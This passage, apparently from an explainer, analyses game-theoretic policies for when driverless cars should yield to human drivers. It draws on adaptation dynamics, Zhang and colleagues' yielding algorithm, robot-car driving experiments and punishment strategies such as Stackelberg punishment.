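People in the model change their behaviour slowly enough to learn the average reward from each move. Zhang and colleagues use three standard rules for how people respond. In the formulas, U is the average reward from yielding, V is the average from pushing, and M = pU + (1 − p)V is the average across everyone. The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive, and zero otherwise.

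Under *replicator dynamics*, people imitate each other. Each person looks at someone else at random and may copy that person's move if it earned more. The share of people who yield changes at the rate:

dp/dt = p(U − M)

Under *Brown-Nash-von Neumann dynamics*, people compare a move with the average reward. They may switch to the move if it earns more than people earn on average:

dp/dt = [U − M]₊ − p([U − M]₊ + [V − M]₊)

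*Smith dynamics* comes from a 1984 model of how traffic spreads over a road network. People compare the two moves directly and may switch to the better one:

dp/dt = (1 − p)[U − V]₊ − p[V − U]₊

All of the rules depend on A = U − V, although they look different. Yielding differs from the average payoff by U − M = (1 − p)A, and pushing by V − M = −pA. Substituting these into the rules gives much simpler formulas.

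| Rule | dp/dt when yielding earns more (A > 0) | dp/dt when pushing earns more (A < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | A · p(1 − p) | A · p(1 − p) |
| Brown-Nash-von Neumann | A · (1 − p)² | A · p² |
| Smith | A · (1 − p) | A · p |

Each formula multiplies A by a number that is never negative, so more people yield when yielding earns more than pushing, and fewer yield when it earns less. The same is true of a population that mixes the three rules.

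The main text of the paper misprints the Brown-Nash-von Neumann formula, with a minus sign instead of a plus between the last two brackets. A model programmed with the minus sign would make people yield *more* when pushing brings a higher payoff. The appendix has the correct sign, as does *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025).

The speed of change depends on the rule. Suppose 90% of people yield at first and the agent always yields. Solving the equations shows that the share who yield falls to 10% fastest under Smith dynamics. It takes twice as long under replicator dynamics and four times as long under Brown-Nash-von Neumann dynamics. Replicator dynamics models imitation, which starts slowly because there are few pushers to copy. None of the rules gives the time in weeks or years, so a designer would have to estimate that from data.

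### Why an agent that always yields ends up facing only people who push

If the agent always yields, q is 1 and A equals −T, which is negative. Each formula in the right-hand column of the table is then negative whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the share of people who yield keeps falling. It cannot level off above zero, because the formula would still be negative at that level, so it approaches zero.

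The model assumes that at least a few people push at the start, because pure imitators would otherwise have nobody to copy. The proof also works for any fixed yielding rate above L, since A is negative there too. In Type C, an agent that yields just 2% of the time would eventually face only people who push.

The next table compares an encounter in which both sides yield with what the always-yielding agent faces once everyone pushes.

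| Type | Physical risk | Total reward for both sides | Agent's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00078 → 0.00109 | 131.0 → 114.7 | 65.5 → 17.9 |
| B | 0.00147 → 0.00134 | 107.1 → 68.7 | 53.5 → −0.1 |
| C | 0.00058 → 0.00073 | 120.6 → 136.1 | 60.3 → 40.8 |
| D | 0.00057 → 0.00044 | 112.3 → 138.1 | 56.1 → 49.9 |

The agent loses in every type, but exploitation increases physical risk only in Types A and C. In Type D, exploitation makes encounters safer and raises the total reward, so the only reason to prevent it would be that the gains go to the wrong party. In Type A, the increase in risk is easy to miss in early testing. Zhang and colleagues start their simulation with 90% of people yielding, which gives a risk of 0.00081, so the always-yielding agent looks safe until people learn to exploit it.

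### How well the rules describe people

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) provides the most relevant laboratory evidence. Students played hawk-dove, the biologists' name for chicken. The payoffs were three times those in the first chicken table (9 each if both yield, 15 for the pusher and 3 for the yielder if only one pushes, and nothing if both push), so the indifference point was again one third. In each of eight sessions, 10 or 12 students played for 20 periods of two minutes. They could switch moves at any time and immediately saw the effect on their earnings.

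When everyone played against everyone else, the share of pushers settled close to two thirds, the level at which both moves earned the same. When the experimenters divided the same students into two groups that played only against each other, one group moved towards pushing and the other towards yielding. Nobody told the students that the matching had changed. Members of the yielding group mostly chose the move with the higher immediate payoff, even though their group was heading for 3 points while the other earned 15.

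People and driverless cars are also two separate groups, so this result supports the model's prediction that one side can end up yielding to the other. In the laboratory, either group could become the one that pushed, but a designer who makes the agent always yield has already decided that it will be people.

However, the students had a live display of their own payoffs and the other side's moves, while drivers have only their memory of a few encounters, which can mislead them when the agent yields at a rate close to L. For example, a Type A agent might yield 73% of the time, just below the indifference point. A person who tries each move once will earn 96.8 by pushing if the agent yields, more than yielding can ever earn. So 73% of such people would conclude that pushing is better, although on average it is slightly worse.

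*Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, 2025) shows that when people learn from small samples, a mixture of pushing and yielding can be stable. Many standard rules instead predict that each side will settle on one move. Small samples don't protect an agent that always yields, because people need only one try to learn that pushing works. With small samples, an agent may also have to yield well below L before most people notice that they do better by yielding.

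### How a safety device can change the game

Safety equipment can change the payoffs, especially the loss from a standoff. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis tested this in their 2023 driving experiment with 300 people in 150 pairs. The experiment shows how people respond when a device reduces what they lose by pushing. Both drivers in each pair were human, so it is not direct evidence of how people treat an AI agent.

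The participants used a web browser to drive palm-sized robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Each pair played ten rounds. A driver could earn up to $1.50 in a round, but earned less the longer they took to reach the other end, and nothing if they crashed. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%. In the main experiment, 120 pairs drove manually or with automatic braking, automatic steering, or both. Half of the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

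Call the reward for an unobstructed drive b and the cost of swerving c. A driver who swerves earns b − c. A driver who goes straight earns b if the other swerves and nothing if they crash. The temptation is c and the standoff cost is b − c, so the indifference point is 1 − c/b. Autosteering makes both cars swerve at the last moment if neither driver does. If an automatic swerve costs c*, two drivers who go straight each earn b − c* instead of nothing. This reduces the standoff cost to c* − c.

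For illustration, let b be 10 and c be 4, so that swerving always earns 6.

| Steering | Reward if both go straight | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | 0.6 |
| Automatic swerve costs 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Automatic swerve costs 3 | 7 | None, because going straight always earns more |

The middle row is still chicken, but a driver now has to push much more often to make the other one yield. In the bottom row, pushing is better whatever the other driver does. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, though it isn't strictly one, because two drivers who push (7 each) do better than two who swerve (6 each). The drivers could do better still by taking turns, averaging 8 each, but neither has an immediate reason to be the first to swerve.

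The experiment largely confirmed the prediction. Without messaging, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with manual steering and 4.7% with autosteering. Automatic braking raised the figure to 48.6%. It stopped the cars once, which gave people time to decide who should go, but they still had to avoid the crash themselves.

Drivers who can take turns share the cost of yielding, and messaging made this more common except when autosteering was present.

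| Condition | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both devices | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The condition with both devices helps separate payoffs from other causes. In it, the experimenters made an automatic swerve cost more than a manual one, so the game was still chicken. One driver gave way about as often as with automatic braking alone, as the payoffs would suggest. But people rarely took turns, even when they could send messages, although taking turns would have earned them more. Shirado's group suggests that people stop seeing the encounter as a shared problem when a machine will solve it for them, an effect the payoff model doesn't include.

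Autosteering reduced crashes, and drivers earned about 12.5 cents more per round than with manual steering. They also earned more than the pairs who successfully took turns, which suggests that the automatic swerve cost little and that going straight was the best way to play.

In the experiment, both cars swerved and shared the loss. Against a driverless car that always gives way at the last moment, a person who pushes bears none of that loss, so the standoff cost is negative and no yielding rate will make a self-seeking person yield. To change that, the car has to impose some loss on people who push, such as a delay, even when it prevents the crash.

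The remaining 30 pairs had autosteering for only half the game. For 15 of them, the experimenters switched it on after the fifth round, and people quickly stopped giving way. The other 15 had it switched off at that point, and people did not detectably start giving way again in the remaining five rounds. A modest recovery could have gone unnoticed in so few pairs. Still, the adaptation rules depend only on current payoffs, so they cannot explain a habit that continues after its cause is gone. A designer who corrects an overly accommodating agent should plan for the possibility that people may unlearn pushing more slowly than they learned it.

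### Whether people think the cars are real

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the robot cars with virtual ones, again with two human drivers. Each of the 120 pairs completed ten rounds. The payoffs, controls and camera views were nearly identical in the two versions, and participants knew which kind of car they were driving.

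| Without autosteering | Virtual cars | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, no messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes, messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Turn-taking, no messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Turn-taking, messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

With autosteering, crashes were rare in both versions and nobody took turns in either, whether or not participants could send messages. One participant explained, "I knew that the automatic steering would save me". Drivers of real cars without autosteering were more likely to describe taking turns and being courteous.

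People crashed more often in the virtual version than with real cars, even though a crash cost them the same amount of money. They also took turns more often than drivers of real cars when they could not communicate, and less often when they could. A designer who estimates p from a simulator should therefore check it against a trial with physical vehicles, and give people the same means of signalling they will have on the road.

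## Setting how often the agent gives way

In a game of chicken, the designer controls q, the rate at which the agent yields. People learn to push if the agent yields more often than the indifference point L, but if it yields much less often, it pushes at people who would have given way anyway. To choose q, Zhang and colleagues have the designer set ε, the highest acceptable physical risk per encounter, and use an algorithm to find the policy within that limit that maximises the combined reward of the person and the agent.

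### The algorithm

The algorithm considers only *settled points*, combinations of q and p (the share of people who yield) at which people have stopped changing their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues restrict the search this way because it is hard to design a policy for people who are still adapting. A settled point need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the designer can hold the agent's rate fixed even if the agent could earn more by changing it.

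1. Calculate L from the rewards. Above L everyone ends up pushing, and below it everyone ends up yielding. At exactly L, any mixture of yielding and pushing can last.
2. Work out the physical risk at each settled point and discard those above ε.
3. Pick the remaining point with the highest total reward, and call its values p\* and q\*.
4. If q\* differs from L, make the agent yield at the rate q\* from then on. If q\* equals L, the agent has to steer people towards p\*, because they could otherwise stay at any mixture. It keeps observing p and yields at the rate

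q = L − G(p\* − p)

The designer chooses G, a positive number. If G is 1, the agent yields one percentage point less often for each percentage point by which people fall short of the target.

The next table shows the search applied to Type A, the stop-sign case, with the risk limit of 0.0009 that Zhang and colleagues used. Here L is 0.736.

| Settled behaviour | What the limit allows | Highest total reward |
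|---|---|---|
| Everyone pushes (q above 0.736) | Nothing, since the risk is at least 0.00109 | None |
| Everyone yields (q below 0.736) | q of at least 0.613 | Just under 126.7 |
| Any mixture (q equal to 0.736) | p of at least 0.884 | 126.7, if everyone yields |

The algorithm therefore aims for a state in which everyone in the population yields and the agent yields 73.6% of the time. The risk there is 0.00086, the lowest at any settled point, so the algorithm would find no solution under a stricter limit.

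### Why people move towards the target

Zhang and colleagues prove that p and q converge to the chosen point if people adapt by replicator, Brown-Nash-von Neumann or Smith dynamics, or by any mixture of them. The theorem requires only that some people yield and some push at the start. The proof depends on the sign of A, the payoff advantage of yielding. With T for the temptation and S for the standoff cost, the earlier formula for A can be rewritten as:

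A = (S + T)(L − q)

The agent can therefore raise p by yielding less often than L, and lower it by yielding more often. Suppose 90% of people yield in Type A and the target is 100%. With G at 1, the agent yields 63.6% of the time. Yielding then earns people 11.8 points more than pushing, so more of them yield. If the target were 80%, the agent would yield more often than L, and p would fall towards 80%.

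The incentive to yield shrinks as people approach the target. When 99% of people yield, yielding earns only 1.2 points more than pushing, and at the target it earns nothing extra. Real drivers would probably stop noticing the difference before they reached the target.

A designer could leave a margin by fixing the yielding rate at 65%. Because this rate is below L, yielding would always earn 10.2 points more than pushing, and everyone in the model would still end up yielding. The margin seems worthwhile because, based on the published payoffs, it would reduce total reward by only 1.4 points and raise the risk only from 0.00086 to 0.00089.

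### What the simulations tested

Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of simulation, each for 100,000 time steps. One solved the adaptation equations numerically. The other sampled 1,000 pairs of people and agents and let each person switch moves at random, with probabilities that depended on the rewards. They tested the three adaptation rules separately and in an equal mixture. In Type A, 90% of people yielded at the start, and the algorithm reached its target. In Type B, they also varied the starting share, and the algorithm brought the risk within the limit.

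The simulated people follow the same rules that the theorem assumes, so the runs show that the method still works despite random variation in a sample, but not that real drivers would respond as predicted. The runs also use only the table of payoffs and risks, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the algorithm with detailed vehicle movements.

### Results for the four types

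Zhang and colleagues compared the algorithm with an agent that always yields and with the mixed equilibrium, in which people and agents yield at the rate L. Both are settled points, so the algorithm's search includes them. Its long-run total reward therefore cannot be lower than that of either one, unless the risk limit rules that one out.

The table below recalculates the results from the published payoffs and risks. Each cell gives total reward, then physical risk.

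| Type | Always yielding | Mixed equilibrium | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 114.7; 0.00109 | 105.9; 0.00095 | 126.7; 0.00086 |
| B, with a limit of 0.0014 | 68.7; 0.00134 | 101.2; 0.00146 | 86.4; 0.00140 |
| C, with no binding limit | 136.1; 0.00073 | 82.1; 0.00148 | 136.1; 0.00073 |
| D | 138.1; 0.00044 | 101.8; 0.00067 | 138.1; 0.00044 |

The method's clearest success is Type A, where it raises total reward by 10% and cuts risk by 21% compared with always yielding. The mixed equilibrium is also safer than always yielding, but it earns less because both sides push in 7% of encounters and lose a lot of reward when they do.

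In Type B, the road with falling rocks, the risk when everyone yields is 0.00134 + 0.00013q, which reaches the limit of 0.0014 when q is 0.46. The algorithm therefore has the agent yield 46% of the time. This earns 17.7 points more than always yielding but causes six more crashes per 100,000 encounters. With a looser limit, the agent could yield more often, up to L, where the total reward is 105.0 and the risk is 0.00146. These policies form a *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies where improving either safety or performance worsens the other. Along it, each additional crash per 100,000 encounters comes with about three more points of total reward per encounter. The algorithm takes ε as given, so the designer has to decide whether the extra reward justifies the extra crashes.

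The algorithm offers almost no benefit in Type C, the ordinary lane change, because an agent that always yields already gets the highest total reward. The safest settled point requires an agent that pushes 98.6% of the time and people who always yield, and it prevents about two crashes per million encounters. Zhang and colleagues call this advantage negligible in the extended version of their paper. Their simulation used a risk limit of 0.000729, slightly below the rounded risk of 0.00073 they publish for always yielding. The algorithm chose always yielding in the simulation, but using the rounded risk, it would choose an agent that pushes more than 99% of the time. A designer should not let such a small rounding difference decide between such different agents.

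In Type D, the high-speed lane change, always yielding gives the highest total reward and the lowest risk. People earn 88.2 and the agent earns 49.9. Never yielding does equally well once everyone else yields, but with the rewards swapped. The algorithm has no basis for choosing between the two policies. If people already push, however, always yielding avoids the standoffs that would occur while they learned to give way.

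### When the estimate of L is wrong

The feedback rule partly corrects a wrong estimate of L, an advantage the theorem does not show. If a designer calculates L as 0.736 in Type A but people's real payoffs make it 0.70, an agent that yields a fixed 73.6% of the time is too accommodating, and everyone learns to push. The risk then rises to 0.00119, which is higher than if the agent always yielded.

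An agent that follows the feedback rule with G = 1 yields less often as people start to push. It settles at yielding 70% of the time, at which point about 96% of people yield and the risk is about 0.00088. The shortfall in people's yielding equals the error in L divided by G, so with G = 0.1 only 64% of people would yield.

Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards and risks stay fixed, and list this as a limitation. On a real road, L probably changes with the traffic and the weather, so the correction would be useful even after careful measurement. But the agent needs a reliable count of how often people yield, because G also multiplies any error in that count.

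Type B needs no such correction. The algorithm has the agent yield 46% of the time, well below L (95%), so a moderate error in L would not make pushing worthwhile.

### The risk while people are still learning

A firm may discover the problem only after people have learned to push. Suppose only 10% of people yield in Type A when the firm switches to the algorithm. With G at 1, the feedback rule gives the agent a yield rate of 0.736 − 0.9, or about −0.16, which is impossible. The obvious fix is to use zero whenever the rule gives a negative number. The proof still works, because zero is below L, but the agent then always pushes while 90% of people are pushing too.

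| At the start, with 10% of people yielding | Always yielding | Feedback rule, cut off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Physical risk | 0.00106 | 0.00143 |
| Total reward | 116.4 | −113.1 |

These figures are calculated from the published table and do not appear in the paper. Until about two thirds of people yield, the agent remains more dangerous than one that always yields to a population of pushers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that early effects can matter for safety but leave them for future work. Their Type A comparison starts at 90%, where the problem does not arise.

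Reducing G makes the start less dangerous but may cause more crashes overall. With G at 0.1, the agent initially yields 65% of the time and the risk is 0.00119. But yielding then earns people only 10.7 points more than pushing, compared with 87.2 points more when the agent never yields. People in the model adapt at a speed proportional to this difference, so they learn about eight times more slowly. For the same small change in behaviour, the gentler policy causes nearly three times as many extra crashes.

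If the learning period is short, the later reduction in crashes can outweigh the early crashes. Each encounter at the target is 0.00023 less risky than one with an agent that always yields, so about 1.6 of them offset the added risk of one encounter at the start. But without a time scale, a designer cannot tell whether the dangerous period would last a week or several years. The people hurt early on are also not the ones who benefit later. A firm could shorten the period by announcing the change, so that drivers don't have to learn about it through standoffs, and could start on roads where a standoff causes delay rather than danger.

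### Who gains and who loses

The algorithm maximises total reward regardless of how the two sides share it. In Type A, it shifts a large amount of reward from people to the agent.

| Type A | Person's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Agent always yields, person pushes | 96.8 | 17.9 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Algorithm | 52.9 | 73.8 |

People who pushed lose 43.9 points per encounter, but they have little reason to complain, since they gained part of this at the agent's expense. Considerate drivers who always yielded to the accommodating car have more reason to complain. They used to earn 65.5 points and now earn 52.9, because the car pushes in about a quarter of their encounters. Only a conditional strategy could spare them this loss.

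People also gain nothing compared with the mixed equilibrium. When the agent yields at rate L, a person earns 52.9 whatever they do, so the agent gets the whole improvement of 20.8 points. But people do better as the agent yields more often, and L is the highest rate at which they can settle into always yielding, so the Type A solution is as generous as a fixed-rate agent can be within these limits.

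That generosity depends on the designer caring about both sides. If a taxi firm maximised only its own reward, with the same risk limit of 0.0009, its cars would yield 61% of the time. The firm would earn 77.6 per encounter and other drivers 47.1. Without a risk limit, the same method would produce cars that never yield. Other drivers would then earn 17.9, and the risk would be 0.00109. Regulators who approve such a system should therefore check both its crash rate and whose reward it maximises.

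### Whether a car may deliberately ignore its safety distance

In the narrow-road simulation, a car pushes by ignoring its safety distance, the gap it would otherwise keep from the other vehicle. Under the Type A solution, the car does this on purpose in 26% of encounters. There are fewer crashes overall, but about a third of the remaining crashes happen in those encounters. With an agent that always yields, every crash eventually happens in an encounter where a human chose to push.

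Whether a driverless car may push ahead at random is a legal question. The first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems passed a United Nations vehicle standards forum in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that a draft from January requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". A careful driver who insists on a turn usually keeps enough room to stop, and certainly does not decide at random when to give it up. A firm could argue that its policy reduces crashes and that good drivers also insist on their turn, but it would find the policy difficult to defend to someone injured in one of the deliberate pushes.

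Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, encountered the same difficulty in research on pedestrians. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing point and repeatedly choose between moving slowly and moving fast. The optimal vehicle always keeps a small chance of not yielding so that it can get through a busy area, and this occasionally leads to a collision. Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical and point out that the law might treat a death caused by such programming as premeditated.

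They suggest replacing the rare collision with a milder penalty that people experience more often. A vehicle could sound its horn or come uncomfortably close. It is unclear whether even these measures would be legal, because engineers rarely design machines to make members of the public worse off. Britain's law commissions asked in a public consultation whether automated vehicles should ever be allowed to "edge through pedestrians" (TransportXtra, *Law review for automated vehicles*, 2018).

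Waymo's recent changes show that a car can also be assertive without using a randomised threat. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crosswalk. Ludwick, the Waymo product director, said that the company needed more assertive driving to expand in San Francisco.

### Pushing inside a hard safety limit

A safer design would let the car push but have it brake whenever a crash becomes likely. People would then yield only if pushing delayed them enough. In Type A, a person who keeps pushing until the car brakes gets 96.8 points minus a penalty for the delay, compared with 17.9 for yielding. Yielding to a push becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 78.9 points, which is most of the value of an unobstructed drive. A penalty of 110 points would put L at about one half.

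A car could impose such a delay by stopping in the way on a single-lane road, but not at a junction, where the other driver would already have gone through. Zhang and colleagues' model cannot represent this tactic directly. They list the model's fixed intentions and its restriction to two moves as limitations.

But the model suggests that deterrence doesn't require danger, because the loss that deters people in Type A comes from wasted fuel. If a car could impose the same loss without the added danger, people would learn to yield just as quickly. The designer should therefore look for pushes that delay the other driver but leave the car enough room to stop.

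Some experimental evidence suggests that people yield even when they are protected. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 volunteers each make 20 crossings in front of a real self-driving vehicle. Its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps so that they also moved slowly. Whenever the vehicle and a participant were on course to collide, the vehicle used Sequential Chicken to choose between full and half speed. A passenger could stop it at once by releasing a switch.

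Most pedestrians gave way before reaching the collision point if the vehicle had not. The vehicle went on to pass first in 43% of the recorded moments of conflict. The model fitted people's choices best when it treated being in the same spot as the vehicle as only as bad as losing three seconds. A real collision is much worse than a three-second delay, so participants may have been avoiding an uncomfortable closeness, or may have trusted the passenger to protect them.

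The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved all said they were deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection. They took advantage of the hard safety limit even though they had been told that an emergency stop would make them "dead" and fail the crossing. On a street, a person who forced an emergency stop would get across.

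The experiment supports the idea that a slow, assertive vehicle can win some contests without endangering anyone, but it does not show that the effect lasts. Soni and Fox did not compare the vehicle with one that always yields, and their analysis pools all 20 crossings, so it cannot show whether people became more assertive with experience. An earlier study by the same research group suggests that people's behaviour depends heavily on how much danger they perceive. Camara and Fox report that people who walked towards each other in a laboratory also behaved as if a collision were about as bad as a three-second delay. In virtual reality, where a simulated vehicle could hit them, people accepted almost any delay to avoid a collision.

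### Work since 2023

No published study appears to have tested the algorithm with real people. Later research has addressed parts of the problem separately. *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Tian and Lin, 2025) also uses evolutionary game theory, but to coordinate autonomous vehicles with each other. Such vehicles can run software designed for cooperation, so the method does not have to deal with people who learn to exploit it.

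*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers the detailed movements that Zhang and colleagues left out. Its controller predicts the other vehicle's path and decides within a single encounter who should cross first. In one left-turn test, the car slowed to about two metres per second, let the other vehicle clear the junction and then crossed without stopping. A controller like this could carry out the decision to yield or push, while a slower process adjusted how often the car did each. Together they would also let a car abandon a push in time, though this again raises the question of whether people would take the push seriously.

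The closest evidence on how people adapt is discouraging. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports driving experiments in which an autonomous car used an existing game-theoretic method to make people slow down. The method worked at first, but by the end people were passing the car more often.

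## Answering selfish moves with punishment and reciprocity

An agent that yields at a fixed rate treats considerate people and bullies alike, and in a prisoner's dilemma it cannot discourage the bullies. An agent that bases its moves on how its partner has behaved can discourage them, but only if the partner cares enough about later encounters.

### How much the future must count

Economists describe this with a *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A point in the next encounter is worth δ points now, a point in the one after is worth δ², and so on. The factor can stand for impatience or for the chance that the two sides will meet again. If that chance is always 2/3, they meet three times on average.

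The payoffs below are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 5 for a lone push, 3 each if both yield, 1 each if both push and 0 for a lone yield. The harshest conditional strategy, *grim trigger*, yields until the partner pushes once and then pushes forever. A partner who always yields to it earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A partner who pushes earns 5 now and at most 1 in every later encounter:

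5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Yielding is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

Tit for tat needs more patience from the partner because it stops punishing as soon as the partner yields. The partner can alternate between pushing and yielding, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5 / (1 − δ²). Compared with always yielding, each push gains 2 points now but loses 3 the next time. Always yielding is therefore at least as good if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

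A commuter who meets the same fleet every day may easily pass both tests, but a tourist driving through town once has a δ near zero, so threats about the next encounter will have no effect.

The *folk theorem* of game theory generalises these results. If both sides care enough about the future, the threat of punishment can sustain many patterns of behaviour besides mutual yielding. Most of these patterns give one side more than the other (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021, *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*). A designer who introduces punishment still has to choose which pattern it should enforce.

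### What one mistake does

If two tit-for-tat players are yielding to each other and one pushes by accident, the other pushes back in the next encounter, just as the first returns to yielding. They then take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points each per encounter instead of 3. A second mistake can leave them both pushing and earning 1 point each.

Mistakes do more damage when players move in turn. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) calculated the results of 100-round games in which each move had a 5% chance of being a mistake. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 3, so perfect cooperation would have earned each player 200. Two tit-for-tat players averaged 104.5 because, after one mistake, both kept defecting until another mistake restored cooperation.

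A strategy called Forgiver pushes once after its partner pushes, then yields again whatever the partner did in the meantime. Two Forgivers recover from a mistake in three rounds. The next table shows the advantages and disadvantages of this strategy.

| Total over 100 rounds | Agent plays tit for tat | Agent plays Forgiver |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's total, if the partner plays the same strategy | 104.5 | 174.8 |
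| Partner's total from always yielding | 176.6 | 177.2 |
| Partner's total from always pushing | 24.8 | 148.4 |
| Agent's total against someone who always pushes | 5.1 | −36.1 |

A self-seeking partner still does better by yielding to Forgiver than by pushing, as long as cooperation is worth enough. But the agent loses more to people who push regardless. When nobody makes mistakes, someone who always pushes against Forgiver gets the benefit of a yield every second round, so yielding is better only if that benefit is more than twice what the yielder gives up. With 5% mistakes, the threshold is about 2.3 times, according to the formula derived by Zagorsky and colleagues.

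*Generous tit for tat* forgives at random. After a push, it yields anyway with some probability g. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) cites earlier research showing that this strategy is more stable than strict tit for tat when moves sometimes go wrong. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, someone who pushes once and then yields gains 2 points now and loses an average of 3(1 − g) next time. Yielding is therefore the better choice only if

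δ ≥ 2 / (3(1 − g))

An agent that forgives 10% of pushes needs partners with a δ of at least 0.74. Even if partners care as much about the future as about the present, it can forgive no more than a third of pushes. It also has to forgive unpredictably, or people will learn which pushes will go unpunished. If two agents both forgive 10% of the time, a single mistake sets off nine retaliations on average. If both forgive a third of the time, it sets off two.

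### Choosing the cheapest punishment

Tit for tat copies the other player's last move, but an agent may have other ways to make a bully worse off. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, by Matt Cooper and colleagues at Brown University, treats choosing a punishment as an optimisation problem. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks the best response to it. Here the agent is the leader, and it looks for the strategy that earns it the most while keeping the bully's reward down to a set value.

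Let π be the agent's strategy and M(π) the partner's best response to it. V_A and V_P are the rewards of the agent and the partner. A *Stackelberg punishment* solves

maximise V_A(π, M(π)) subject to V_P(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

The designer chooses the cap θ. The constraint applies to the partner's best response, so a bully cannot escape the punishment by finding a better reply.

Suppose a car is about to cross a one-lane bridge, and a driver who bullied it last time is approaching from the other side. The driver can see how the car is crossing and can either wait or take a detour.

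| Car's move | Driver's reward for waiting | Driver's reward for a detour | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross quickly | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Cross slowly | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Stop on the bridge | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With a cap of 6, the car loses the fewest points by punishing the driver with a slow crossing, which earns the car 4 points less than a quick one. Stopping on the bridge would also meet the cap, but the car would lose 10 points. With a cap of 5, the car should cross slowly half the time and stop half the time. The driver then averages (6 + 4) / 2 = 5, and so does the car. No strategy can hold the driver below 4, because the driver can always take the detour.

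An algorithm can solve such problems quickly when the two sides alternate moves and chance plays no part. It works backwards from the possible endings and records the best result the agent can get for each reward the partner might receive. If the sides move at the same time or chance affects the outcome, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Real driving involves both simultaneous moves and chance, so a designer would have to simplify the encounter first.

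### The bridge experiment

Cooper and colleagues tested the idea in an online game with 55 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person drove a car towards a one-lane bridge 20 times while a self-driving car approached from the other end. The car that started closer had the right of way, and each person started closer half the time. A crossing paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds it took.

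For 18 participants, the self-driving car was cautious. It waited when the person had the right of way, and when the car had the right of way, it backed off the bridge if the person kept driving. For the other 37, the car behaved the same way until the person bullied it by forcing it off the bridge or blocking it until time ran out. It then used a Stackelberg punishment in the next round, taking the bridge first and driving slowly to hold the person up for about 18 seconds, so that they could earn no more than two cents. If the person respected the right of way in that round, the car cooperated again. The car sounded its horn while the person was bullying it and throughout the punishment.

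| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

Everyone who bullied the cautious car did so again, compared with just over half of those who bullied the punishing car (p = 0.0016). Most of those who bullied the punishing car again stopped after a few more rounds. People seem to have accepted the punishment, since they rated the punishing car almost as fair as the cautious one.

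The punishment was severe. In the simplified game that Cooper and colleagues used for their calculations, a person earned about 12 cents by crossing first and about 10 by waiting for a car that crossed quickly. Bullying the car therefore earned a person about two cents more but cost them at least eight in the next round, which should deter anyone with a δ above 1/4. The severity may explain why the punishment worked on paid online workers, who had no reason to care about the car.

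The experiment does not separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn. Cooper and colleagues report that without the horn, participants did not understand why the car behaved that way. Survey comments suggest that the delay mattered more than the horn. One participant wrote that the gain from barging through "was quickly lost in the next round". Still, people may just think the car is broken if it delays them without explanation.

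The car also had advantages that it would lack on a street. It met the same person again within seconds and never had to identify them. The bridge let it block the other driver safely, and nobody was waiting behind. The calculation also showed that the car could earn the most by crossing first every time, whoever had the right of way. It cooperated in normal rounds only because the designers had programmed it to follow the rules.

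### Controlling the partner's payoff

Besides punishing individual selfish moves, some conditional strategies can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson (2012) discovered these *zero-determinant strategies* in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. The name refers to a determinant in their proof, which the strategies set to zero.

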